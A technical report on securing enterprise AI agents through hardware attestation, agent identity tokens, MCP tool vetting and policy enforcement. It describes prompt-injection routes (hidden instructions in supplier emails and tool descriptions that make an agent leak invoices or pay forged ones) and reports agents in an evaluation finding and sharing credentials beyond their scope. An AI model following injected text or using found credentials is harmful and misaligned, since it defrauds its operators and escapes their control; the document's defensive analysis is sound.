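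These results are weaker evidence about the hardware than they seem. The prototype did not yet have the isolation between privilege levels, and the tests ran without trusted boot. The tools were mock-ups, and each attack had a policy written to stop it. Those policies would presumably have blocked the same calls on an unprotected server. The hardware would stop a cloud operator from removing the policies, but the attack tests did not include such an operator. Bodea and colleagues did use an automated prover to verify their attestation protocol, assuming that the underlying hardware reports are sound.

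Forough and colleagues write that Omega's evaluation shows how trivially an attacker can impersonate a tool server without hardware-backed attestation. But Bodea and colleagues left such attacks out of that evaluation because they thought Omega's design prevented them. Omega's protection against fake servers is therefore inferred from its design rather than shown by experiment.

A TEE can also help a user who distrusts the agent's developer. The developer might advertise a safety filter without running it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source filter, or guardrail, and the developer's private agent together in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Users can request a signed report that covers the filter's code and a hash of the question and answer. Verification detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter,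 the report or the answer. Generating answers and running the filters took 25–38% longer than without the enclave.

In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3, one of the filters, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content. A valid report would therefore prove that the filter ran, even if it missed something harmful. A malicious developer could also study the public code and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

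### Attesting the tool servers

MCP servers declare their own capabilities, and the original protocol gives an agent's software no way to verify them. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP, compared with 26.4% when the same tools were ordinary function calls.

The proposed extension, AttestMCP, requires each server to present a certificate of its capabilities, signed by an authority such as a platform vendor. It also authenticates every message, labels prompts that a server tries to insert, and asks the user before data from one server goes to another. With AttestMCP, the attack success rate fell to 12.4%, and the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message. Most of the remaining successful attacks came from malicious text in content that the agent had retrieved legitimately, which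 a certificate cannot detect.

The reduction may be smaller in practice. Maloyan and Namiot used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all of which are now old, and they did not try attacks designed to bypass AttestMCP. They also assumed that users read every approval request carefully. It is also unclear which isolation setting produced AttestMCP's reported success rate of 8.7% for attacks between servers. AttestMCP asks the user for approval by default, but in a separate comparison of isolation settings, asking for approval left a success rate of 31.7%. Forbidding all data flow between servers reduced the rate to 8.7% but cut task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. If AttestMCP's figure comes from this stricter setting, the protection reduces usefulness much more than the default would suggest.

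AttestMCP does not use a TEE, though its name suggests one and Forough and colleagues list it as TEE-backed. A certificate can show who operates a server and what it may do. Showing that the server's host has not altered the server's code would also require hardware attestation, for which MCP has no standard method. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), another proposed extension, reports that public MCP servers publish no attestation. If a single vendor adds it, only MCP hosts that have already agreed on the format can use it, so the paper proposes that MCP's maintainers adopt a common format.

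### Attestation across chains of agents

The difficulty grows when the invoice agent passes a supplier's question to a second agent, which then calls a tool at a third company. Most attestation involves one verifier and one machine. The invoice agent can check the second agent, and the second agent can check the tool, but the manufacturer is relying on a check it did not make. Forough and colleagues say that whether this is reasonable depends on what each party vouched for, the terms of the delegation, and whether the second agent had the authority to vouch for anyone else. They found no complete method for combining such claims while accounting for expiry, revocation and the limits of what the user delegated.

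Researchers have built partial solutions. BlockA2A records agents' actions on a blockchain and can revoke their permissions. CAEC lets agents in separate Arm CCA realms share protected memory once each has attested to the other. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters, which attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This comes closer to verifying that an action was authorised than hashing the code does. But someone still has to translate the job into constraints, and AEGIS would accept an unwanted payment that satisfied all of them.

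Forough and colleagues compared seven systems against nine security goals. TEESlice, CMIF and TEECHAT protect single model queries, and the other four deal directly with agents.

| Security goal | Direct coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of inputs | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice |
| Secrecy of the model | TEESlice, TEECHAT, Omega | CMIF |
| Integrity of execution | TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice, CMIF |
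| Secrecy of memory | CAEC | TEESlice, CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |
| Integrity of tool calls | Omega, AttestMCP | None |
| Authenticity of messages | Omega, AttestMCP | CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Provenance (where a result came from) | AttestMCP, BlockA2A | Omega, CAEC |
| Freshness (no replayed or outdated evidence) | None | Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Resistance to side channels | None | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |

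Omega covers the most goals, five directly and four partially. A company cannot simply fill the gaps by combining systems. CAEC's shared memory, for example, would require hardware changes on AMD SEV-SNP, the platform Omega uses, because SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key. The survey concludes that no established framework yet combines these parts into end-to-end protection for agents in production. Resistance to prompt injection is not among the nine goals, so an injected prompt could make an agent send out the suppliers' bank details even on a system that covers all nine directly.

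### Foundation or complement

Bursell says hardware isolation can underpin agent security, while Forough and colleagues call it one component of a larger architecture. The disagreement mostly disappears once the adversary is specified. If the adversary is the infrastructure operator, every software control depends on a machine the operator can alter, so "foundation" is a fair description of hardware isolation. If the adversary is an outsider who sends an email, hardware isolation is at best a complement to controls that limit what the agent can do. Bursell goes too far when he writes that confidential computing lets others be sure that agents "have not been compromised". That is plausible for tampering by an administrator, but not for attacks like EchoLeak, which required no tampering.

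Hardware protection need not come first, although the word "foundation" also suggests that it should. If the manufacturer runs the harness on its own server, and its few administrators could already approve payments themselves, a TEE removes little risk, and rules on payments and outgoing mail would remove more. The case for a TEE is much stronger if another company hosts the harness and stores the payment credential. But without those rules, a TEE protects the credential from the host while anyone who can email an invoice could still get the agent to misuse it.

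## Giving an agent its own identity and limited authority

If a fraudster gets the invoice agent to misuse its credential, the damage depends on what the credential allows and how long it stays valid. The company will also want to know afterwards whether the clerk, the agent or a thief made the payment. Many agents have no credential of their own. They use a person's login, or a key that somebody created once and never replaced, which makes damage harder to limit and actions harder to trace.

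### Borrowed logins and long-lived keys

People commonly share their own passwords with agents, both at home and at work, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. If the clerk does this, the payment system's log will show that she made the transfer. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log cannot show whether the employee started the action, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route. If the money went to a fraudster and she denies sending it, the company cannot prove or disprove her claim. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, and NIST considers it especially important for financial transactions and health information.

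An agent that runs on the clerk's own computer under her account causes the same problem even if nobody shares a password. Its commands look like hers, and it can open everything she can.

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to a service. It is a bearer credential, meaning the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. NIST notes that these keys give broad access and that people often leave them in configuration files and logs. If three programs share one key, the service cannot tell them apart, and the company cannot cut off one without cutting off the others.

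The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 shows how far the damage can spread. Drift is a chat agent for company websites, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets a company give a program access through a token instead of a password. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon cloud keys. Google later said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all.

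Salesforce accepted the tokens as valid, so the attackers did not need to trick Drift's language model. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for the Drift application. This ended the attackers' access through those tokens, but legitimate Drift customers lost their connections too.

### Four things to identify

NIST wants companies to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, takes the same approach. The invoice agent needs more than one name because the company may need to act on four different things.

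| Identity | In the invoice example | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The invoice agent, version 3.2 | Block a faulty version everywhere |
| Running instance | The copy that started at 9:00 on Monday | Stop one copy that behaves oddly |
| User | The clerk who made the request | Apply her limits, and end the agent's authority when she leaves |
| Task | Monday's payment run | Refuse requests that have nothing to do with it |

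The phrase "agent identity" can refer to a specific instance of an agent or to the software it runs. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, Sharif defines it as a credential for one specific instance. A company's register is more likely to list software. If it records only the software's name, investigators could not distinguish a compromised copy from the clean one that replaced it.

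The user row can also be complicated, because an agent may act for several people within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If two clerks share a payment run, the company has to decide whose limits apply to each payment.

### From registration to a short-lived token

The finance department first registers the agent, recording its name, responsible owner, purpose, permitted tools and review date. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's reading of guidance from the US National Security Agency, reports that the agency wants developers to keep a trusted registry and deny access to any identity or key outside it.

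The owner's main job may come when the agent is retired. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, counts dormant credentials and identities that outlive their agents among the main risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also warns of "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. An invoice agent that gains a tool for editing supplier records should therefore be registered again.

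Next, the running program has to prove that it is the registered agent. A password would have to be stored where the program could read it, and an intruder might read it there too. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) removes the need for that password. It is an open standard for giving a running piece of software a cryptographic identity, called a workload identity.

SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, does this with a helper program on each machine. The helper first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the invoice agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper without presenting a secret. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process and compares that process's properties, such as its user account and the hash of its software package, with the registration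 entry. If they match, the agent receives a signed certificate containing its name.

This check is only as reliable as the operating system that gives the helper its information. A cloud operator who controls the machine could get a certificate for an altered program. Hardware attestation, as used in confidential computing, can prevent this. SPIFFE also gives identical copies of a program the same name unless an administrator registers them separately. To tell the copies apart, the company has to add an instance identifier.

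SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default. The agent uses its certificate to log in to the company's authorization server, which returns an OAuth access token that works only at the payment system and expires after, say, five minutes.

### Binding the token to a key

A thief can still make a payment in five minutes. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth, makes a stolen token useless without the agent's private key. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. When it requests a token, it signs a short message with that key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token.

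With every call, the agent sends the token and a fresh signed proof, which covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time and a hash of the token. The payment system checks that the proof matches the request and that the signing key matches the fingerprint. It can also reject a proof it has already seen. Someone who copied the token from a log file cannot produce the proof because they don't have the private key.

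DPoP would have helped in the Drift case only if the attackers could not have reached the private keys. NIST is right to claim only that it can mitigate "many token theft scenarios." An attacker who takes over the running agent can make it sign new proofs, and a prompt-injected agent will sign them for its own harmful calls. The proof also does not cover the request body, which contains the amount and the account number.

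Key binding also limits what an agent can do with credentials it finds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Biometric Update reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. NIST expects milder cases in companies, where an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for orphaned credentials that would give it more access.

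### Expiry and revocation

A service can check most modern access tokens by verifying the signature and the expiry time. This is fast because the service does not have to contact the authorization server, but the service may keep accepting a token after someone revokes it. If the finance department withdraws the invoice agent's authority at 9:31, a token that expires at 9:35 may keep working for four minutes.

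The payment system could instead check every token with the authorization server. Revocation would then take effect at once, but each check would add a request, and the payment system would depend on the authorization server being available. A sensible compromise is to run this check for payments and accept delayed revocation for harmless lookups.

OAuth also has refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Refresh tokens often last for days or months. A company that shortens its access tokens to five minutes but stores a long-lived refresh token in the same file has gained little, because anyone who steals the file gets both. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds of token. An agent that can prove its identity through SPIFFE may not need refresh tokens for its own access, because it can log in again whenever it needs a token.

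Delegation makes revocation harder. If the invoice agent has passed some of its authority to another agent, revoking the first agent's token does not automatically revoke the second agent's. The authorization server has to record which token came from which, or the second token has to expire quickly. Cutting off a misbehaving agent in an emergency requires more than revoking tokens and belongs with the other shutdown controls.

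### Acting for the clerk without pretending to be her

The agent has so far proved only what it is. To pay invoices for the clerk, it also needs evidence that she asked it to, which OAuth's token exchange provides. The agent sends the clerk's token and its own to the authorization server and requests a new token for the payment system. If the company's policy allows it, the new token names the clerk as its subject and the agent as its actor. The payment system can then apply both parties' limits, and its log will record that the agent paid on the clerk's behalf.

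The token exchange standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the clerk. The payment system then cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, just as if the agent had used the clerk's password. Support for token exchange therefore does not guarantee accountability, and buyers should check whether the product's tokens also identify the agent as the actor.

Three other specifications let a token carry more detail. Ordinary tokens describe permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "payments", which cannot express a maximum amount. Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with structured data, so a token can permit one payment of up to €10,000 for a particular purchase order.

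Transaction Tokens cover the calls between a company's internal services that follow the first call. The payment system might call a fraud check, which calls a currency service. Each receives a short-lived signed token that identifies the original transaction and the user, so the agent's more widely usable access token does not have to be passed to every service.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant connects applications that use the same company login. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) If the invoice agent needs contract data from another vendor's software, the company's login provider signs a statement about the clerk, and the vendor's authorization server exchanges it for an access token. Administrators can set the rules for such connections centrally, and the clerk does not have to approve each one on a consent screen.

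Token exchange (2020), Rich Authorization Requests (2023) and DPoP (2023) are published IETF standards. Transaction Tokens and the Identity Assertion grant started as drafts in the IETF's OAuth working group. In August 2026, NIST still described the grant and WIMSE, an IETF effort that extends workload identity across different systems, as emerging. NIST described Transaction Tokens as an effort to find ways to carry authorisation through chains of people and agents.

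The drafts written specifically for agents are less mature. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which Kasselman and colleagues submitted to the IETF in 2026, describes how to combine workload identity with OAuth and proposes no new protocol. Like Sharif's, it is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing unless a working group adopts it. A company can therefore build most of the invoice agent's identity from finished standards, but products that advertise support for an agent identity standard may implement a draft that will change.

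### The intersection rule

The clerk's authority and the agent's authority are both larger than this task needs. The safe rule is that the agent may do only what the user, the agent's registration, the task and the resource all allow. If $U$, $A$, $T$ and $R$ are the sets of actions that each of them permits, the agent's effective authority is

$$E_0 = U \cap A \cap T \cap R.$$

When an agent delegates to another, the new agent starts from what the previous one had, and its own registration and narrower task can only remove actions:

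$$E_{k+1} = E_k \cap A_{k+1} \cap T_{k+1}, \quad \text{so} \quad E_{k+1} \subseteq E_k.$$

Suppose the clerk may pay invoices of up to €50,000 and edit supplier records. The agent's registration allows payments of up to €10,000 but no edits to those records. Monday's task covers two purchase orders, PO-2209 and PO-2214. The payment system sends money only to accounts in the supplier register.

| Request | Clerk | Agent | Task | Payment system | Result |
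|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €8,200 for PO-2209 to the registered account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| Pay €12,000 for PO-2214 to the registered account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Pay €8,200 for PO-2209 to a new account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay €3,000 for PO-1987, an old order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |

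The agent's token for the payment system might look like this, with names and times in readable form:

```
{
  "issuer": "factory-login",
  "audience": "factory-payments",
  "subject": "clerk-17",
  "actor": "invoice-agent/instance-7f3",
  "transaction": "monday-run-88",
  "authorization_details": {
    "actions": ["submit_payment", "read_status"],
    "purchase_orders": ["PO-2209", "PO-2214"],
    "max_amount_eur": 10000
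  },
  "bound_to_key": "fingerprint-of-7f3-key",
  "expires": "Monday 09:35"
}
```

The supplier of the steel brackets then emails to ask whether its money is on the way. The invoice agent passes the question to a sub-agent that answers suppliers' queries. The sub-agent's registration lets it read the status of any payment in the company. The token it receives is much narrower:

```
{
  "issuer": "factory-login",
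  "audience": "factory-payments",
  "subject": "clerk-17",
  "actor": "query-agent/instance-2c9",
  "previous_actor": "invoice-agent/instance-7f3",
  "transaction": "monday-run-88",
  "authorization_details": {
    "actions": ["read_status"],
    "purchase_orders": ["PO-2209"]
  },
  "bound_to_key": "fingerprint-of-2c9-key",
  "expires": "Monday 09:33"
}
```

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to pay a second invoice, the sub-agent may try to pay it, but the payment system will reject the request. The system will also reject a request for the status of another supplier's payment, even though the sub-agent's registration would normally allow it.

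The authorization server has to calculate the first three sets when it issues the token, and the payment system applies its own rules when the request arrives. The language model should not take part in either step. If it chose the permitted payments after reading the invoices, a fraudster's invoice could influence the list. The task in this example therefore consists of purchase orders, which ordinary software can look up before the agent opens any email.

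The intersection rule would have stopped the patching agent in the six agencies' joint guidance from deleting the firewall logs, because the employee who asked had no right to delete them. The rule is weaker against prompt injection. Paying a forged invoice for PO-2209 that names the registered account and stays below €10,000 is inside all four sets, although the money would at least go to a real supplier.

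A drawback is that the invoice agent must hold the right to read payment statuses just to pass it on, even though it never needs that right for its own work. In a large system, the agent at the top could collect every right its sub-agents might need, which makes it a more valuable target. The company could avoid this by having the authorization server grant the sub-agent's authority directly from the clerk's, but then the invoice agent's rights would no longer limit the sub-agent's.

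### NIST's project and its ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with industry, began work on these questions with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026). In it, the NCCoE asked the public how agents differ from other software, what information an agent's identity needs to include, and which standards to adapt.

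The centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such a project. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them.

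In its response, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, described a gap between what people and agents need from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. Agents need fine-grained decisions about what they may do, from systems that are still maturing. This gap may be a bigger obstacle than missing standards, since the Rich Authorization Requests standard is of little use to a company whose payment system recognises only the label "payments".

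On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post with four authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they require between them:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for.
- The organisation can trace each agent back to whoever launched it.
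- Access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

The invoice agent's registration and tokens cover the first three points fairly well. Separating permission from decision depends on checks outside the model. The reliability of the record depends on who keeps it, and the payment system's own log is better evidence than anything the agent writes about itself. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that separate federal guidance on agent incidents overlooks this kind of evidence, because it recommends monitoring the model, harness, host and network but omits identities, OAuth grants and API tokens. His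 company sells security services, but the Drift case supports him, because the stolen tokens were used at Salesforce, outside the systems of the company that lost them.

NIST intends the tenets to work together. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so the tenets are better suited to finding gaps in a design than to certifying a product.

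The NCCoE plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with complete example systems. It invites comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI.

### Consumer agents

A company can require its own agents to register, but an online shop can't require this of a customer's shopping agent. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not notice that it is dealing with software. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

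The law is also unclear. At a FIDO conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Biometric Update also reports that Frances Zelazny, of the identity company Prove, objected that credit cards are not strongly bound to an identity. Card rules may get a customer's money back, but they do not establish whether the customer authorised the purchase. They may not help at all in cases like the gym assistant removing another customer from a waiting list.

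### Chains across organisations

The tokens in the invoice example work because one authorization server can identify the clerk, both agents and the payment system. If the query agent belongs to another company, the manufacturer's server cannot check its registration, and the other company does not recognize the name "clerk-17". Transaction Tokens are designed for use inside one trust domain, and the Identity Assertion grant requires both applications to trust the same login provider. South's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats trust across domains and repeated delegation as separate use cases that still need work.

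Under the token exchange standard, a service may base its access decision only on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level contents. It must treat the record of earlier agents in the chain as information only. A payment system that follows the standard can therefore log that a request passed through an agent at an unknown company, but will not refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server that issued the token has to make that decision, and in a long chain that server may belong to somebody the manufacturer has never dealt with.

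The token exchange standard also does not require each new token to be narrower than the last. Each server sets its own policy on this, so one careless company in the chain can break the intersection rule for everyone after it. NIST's project will not solve this soon. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the concept paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may.

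### Proof of what the user wanted

Even a delegation token cannot prove that the clerk wanted a particular payment. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raised the same concern about agents that hold a valid passkey when nobody has verified the user's specific intent.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored, Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to the concept paper, proposes adding the user's intent to the chain. Each delegation is a signed statement that narrows the one before it and leads back to a human pseudonym. The foundation claims "near-perfect injection resistance on standardized benchmarks" for its own proposal, because a planted instruction does not change what the agent is authorised to do. This reasoning is sound for actions outside the authorised scope, but the proposal does not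 help with harmful actions inside it.

Someone also has to turn the user's intent into rules that software can check. The clerk asked the agent to pay last week's invoices, and the authorization server turned this into two purchase orders and a maximum of €10,000. She probably also didn't want the agent to pay for brackets that arrived broken. If the agent overlooks the damage recorded on the supplier's delivery note, the payment will go through with every signature and limit in the token still correct.

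## Connecting tools and checking each tool call

The token in the invoice example limits which payments the payment system will accept from the agent. It doesn't protect against the agent connecting to the wrong server or a tool behaving differently from its description. The finance department has to check for both problems when it connects a tool. Then, each time the agent calls the tool, something other than the model has to decide whether to allow that call with that account number and amount.

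### What an MCP server declares

Suppose the manufacturer puts an MCP server in front of its payment system. When the harness connects, it sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the payment tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "submit_payment",
  "description": "Pay a supplier's invoice against a purchase order.",
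  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "purchase_order": { "type": "string" },
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["purchase_order", "account", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

Software can use the input schema to reject a call that has no account number or has a word where the amount should be. The schema doesn't specify which accounts are legitimate, and the server's operator writes it, so the finance department cannot treat it as its own policy.

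A tool's description is mainly for the model, which receives it in its context. The tool's definition can also include annotations about its behaviour, such as a claim that it only reads data. MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and descriptions deserve the same caution.

A server's list of tools can change over time. It can also differ between callers, so a server can hide `submit_payment` from the sub-agent that only answers suppliers' queries. Tool names are unique only within one server. If the purchase-order system and an outside parts catalogue both offer a tool named `search`, the harness has to distinguish them, and it can't rely on the servers' names because two servers may have the same one. The company can avoid this problem by assigning each server a unique prefix.

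### How a client gets access

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the same machine as the harness usually takes its credentials from that machine's settings. For remote servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. The MCP server accepts tokens, an authorization server issues them, and the MCP client, which is part of the harness, requests them. When the invoice agent's harness first contacts the payment server for the clerk, it goes through these steps:

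1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a metadata file, usually adding the permissions that the request needs.
2. The harness reads the file to find out which authorization server is responsible, and then fetches that server's metadata too.
3. The harness identifies itself. In the preferred method, its identifier is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the client.
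4. The harness opens a browser window in which the clerk logs in and consents. Its request names the payment server as the place where it will use the token, and includes a hash of a secret that it has just generated.
5. The browser returns with a one-time code. The harness checks which authorization server issued the code, then exchanges the code and the secret for a token.
6. The harness sends the token with every call to the payment server.

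The secret prevents someone who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The check in step 5 prevents a mix-up attack, in which a dishonest authorization server gets the client to hand over a code that came from an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) says this attack is more common in MCP because a single client deals with many servers. The current version requires clients to check the issuer's name whenever the reply includes one, but does not yet require authorization servers to include it.

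Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that all six authorisation changes in this version of MCP apply long-standing OAuth practice to a setting where clients, servers and authorization servers often belong to different organisations. A company with a well-run login system can therefore reuse most of it for MCP.

A server may require more permissions for a later call. The client is then supposed to request a new token that covers both the old and new permissions, so an agent's authority can grow during a long task. OpenAI recommends pausing for a policy decision or an approval when a task goes beyond its original scope. In the invoice example, the authorization server should apply the intersection rule to every request for a new token, or the agent could gain permissions that Monday's task doesn't need.

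### Why one server must refuse another server's token

The invoice agent might also use an outside MCP server to convert currencies, and the harness has to send that server a token. MCP's standard flow uses bearer tokens, which are not bound to a key. If the payment server accepted every valid token from the manufacturer's authorization server, the currency server's operator could copy the token it received and try to make payments with it.

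For this reason, each token includes its audience, the server that may accept it. The client states the intended server when it requests the token, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every server to reject tokens meant for another server. If the authorization server does not support audiences, the payment server must confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it, or refuse it.

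An MCP server also must not forward the client's token to other services, a practice known as token passthrough. If the currency server fetches exchange rates from a bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban: the bank's logs might show the wrong caller, clients could bypass the currency server's rate limits, and a thief with a stolen token could extract data through the server. *MCP Security Best Practices*, from the security vendor Bastion, describes passthrough as one of the most common mistakes in production systems despite the ban.

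MCP has its own version of the confused deputy. Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many clients to one outside service under a single client identity. When the clerk first consents, the outside service stores a cookie in her browser to record her decision. An attacker can register a client with the proxy and send her a link. If she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the login code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to her data. To prevent this, the proxy has to ask for her consent separately for each client before sending her to the outside service.

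### When the tool itself is the problem

All of this establishes that a client may use a server, but the server can still offer a deceptive tool. The main problems need different controls, and each control leaves a gap.

| Problem | Main control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading description | Review of the full text before approval | The tool does something harmful that the description leaves out |
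| Definition changes after approval | Pinning, which blocks the tool until someone reviews the change | The server's behaviour changes while its definition stays the same |
| Impersonated server | A private registry of approved addresses, with signed proof of who runs each server | Someone takes over the genuine server |
| Compromised package | Signed packages in fixed versions from a private registry | The approved version already contains the malicious code |

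Attackers can use a tool description for prompt injection. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that looks legitimate to the agent and leaks data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. The currency tool's description might tell the model to include the latest invoice in a "notes" field whenever it converts a sum. The model would read this before it opened any email. A reviewer therefore needs to read the exact text the model will receive, because a settings menu may show only the tool's name and a short summary.

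A review of a tool's description is out of date as soon as the operator edits the description. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can do this at any time, or on a timer, without any action from the victim. A locally installed tool changes only when the user installs an update, so the company can inspect the new version, though Schneider says few people do.

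Pinning deals with this by storing a hash of each approved definition. Whenever the harness fetches the list of tools, it compares the hashes. If a definition has changed, the harness disables that tool until its owner has reviewed the change. OpenAI recommends the same treatment for new actions, since an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. MCP defines a notification for changed tool lists but only advises servers to send it, and a dishonest operator would have no reason to.

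Pinning a tool's definition does not pin the code behind it. The malicious Postmark tool in Chu's survey, for example, could have leaked emails under an ordinary description. For a local package, the company can also pin the code by fixing the version and its hash. For a remote server, it would need hardware attestation or have to trust the operator.

A private registry reduces the risk of impersonation because the agent no longer searches for tools in public directories. OpenAI suggests recording each capability's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it, and adding a gateway that prevents agents from using unregistered tools they find. Signatures do not show that a publisher is honest, so someone still has to decide which publishers to include in the registry.

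Connecting to a server can be dangerous even if the agent never calls a tool. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of `mcp-remote`, a package that acts as a proxy to remote MCP servers. A malicious server could hide a command in the address it supplied for the login page. To open the address, the package passed it to the operating system's command shell, which could run the hidden command. This happens while the client is logging in, so a policy on tool calls would not have prevented it.

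At the same stage of the login, the harness also fetches whatever addresses the server supplies. A malicious server can therefore point it at the company's internal network or at the cloud provider's metadata service, which often provides credentials. Model Context Protocol recommends blocking internal addresses and sending these requests through a filtering proxy. It also requires clients to reject login addresses that do not start with `http` or `https`, and forbids opening any login address through a shell.

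Local servers add another risk because they run with the same privileges as the program that starts them. If a client offers one-click installation, it must display the complete command and ask the user to approve it. This is a weak safeguard for an accounts-payable clerk, who can't judge whether a long command is safe. An administrator should make that decision once, for the private registry.

It is hard to tell how common malicious tools are. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, which gives an idea of how many systems a flaw in a popular package might reach. Some of the attacks that vendors cite are demonstrations. For example, Bastion's list of "real-world exploits" includes a 2025 theft of WhatsApp data that Bastion itself describes as a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs.

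### The path of a single call

Even an uncompromised tool will pay the wrong invoice if the agent requests the payment. A policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through, can refuse such a payment.

The model proposes a call to `submit_payment` with a purchase order, an account and an amount. The harness passes the call to the enforcement point, which adds facts that the model cannot influence. It takes the identities of the agent and the clerk from the verified token, and the list of purchase orders in Monday's task from the authorization server. It then sends the call and these facts to a policy engine, which checks them against the rules and returns a decision. If the engine allows the call, the enforcement point forwards it unchanged. The payment server validates the token and applies its own rules before moving any money.

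The second check is useful because the payment system has information that the enforcement point lacks, such as whether another clerk has already paid the invoice by hand. The payment system also receives requests from people and programs that never use the agent. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means enforcing the payment threshold in the payment system.

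Some tools make the first check harder. A payment server might let the agent assemble a batch of payments and then release it with a call that contains only the batch's identifier. Because that call includes no account or amount, the enforcement point has to look up the batch's contents or refuse the call. The server must also check that the batch belongs to the caller, since anyone might guess or copy an identifier.

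### What the enforcement point has to satisfy

Since the early 1970s, computer security researchers have used the term "reference monitor" for a check that a program cannot get around. It must meet three requirements:

- The system invokes it on every access.
- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

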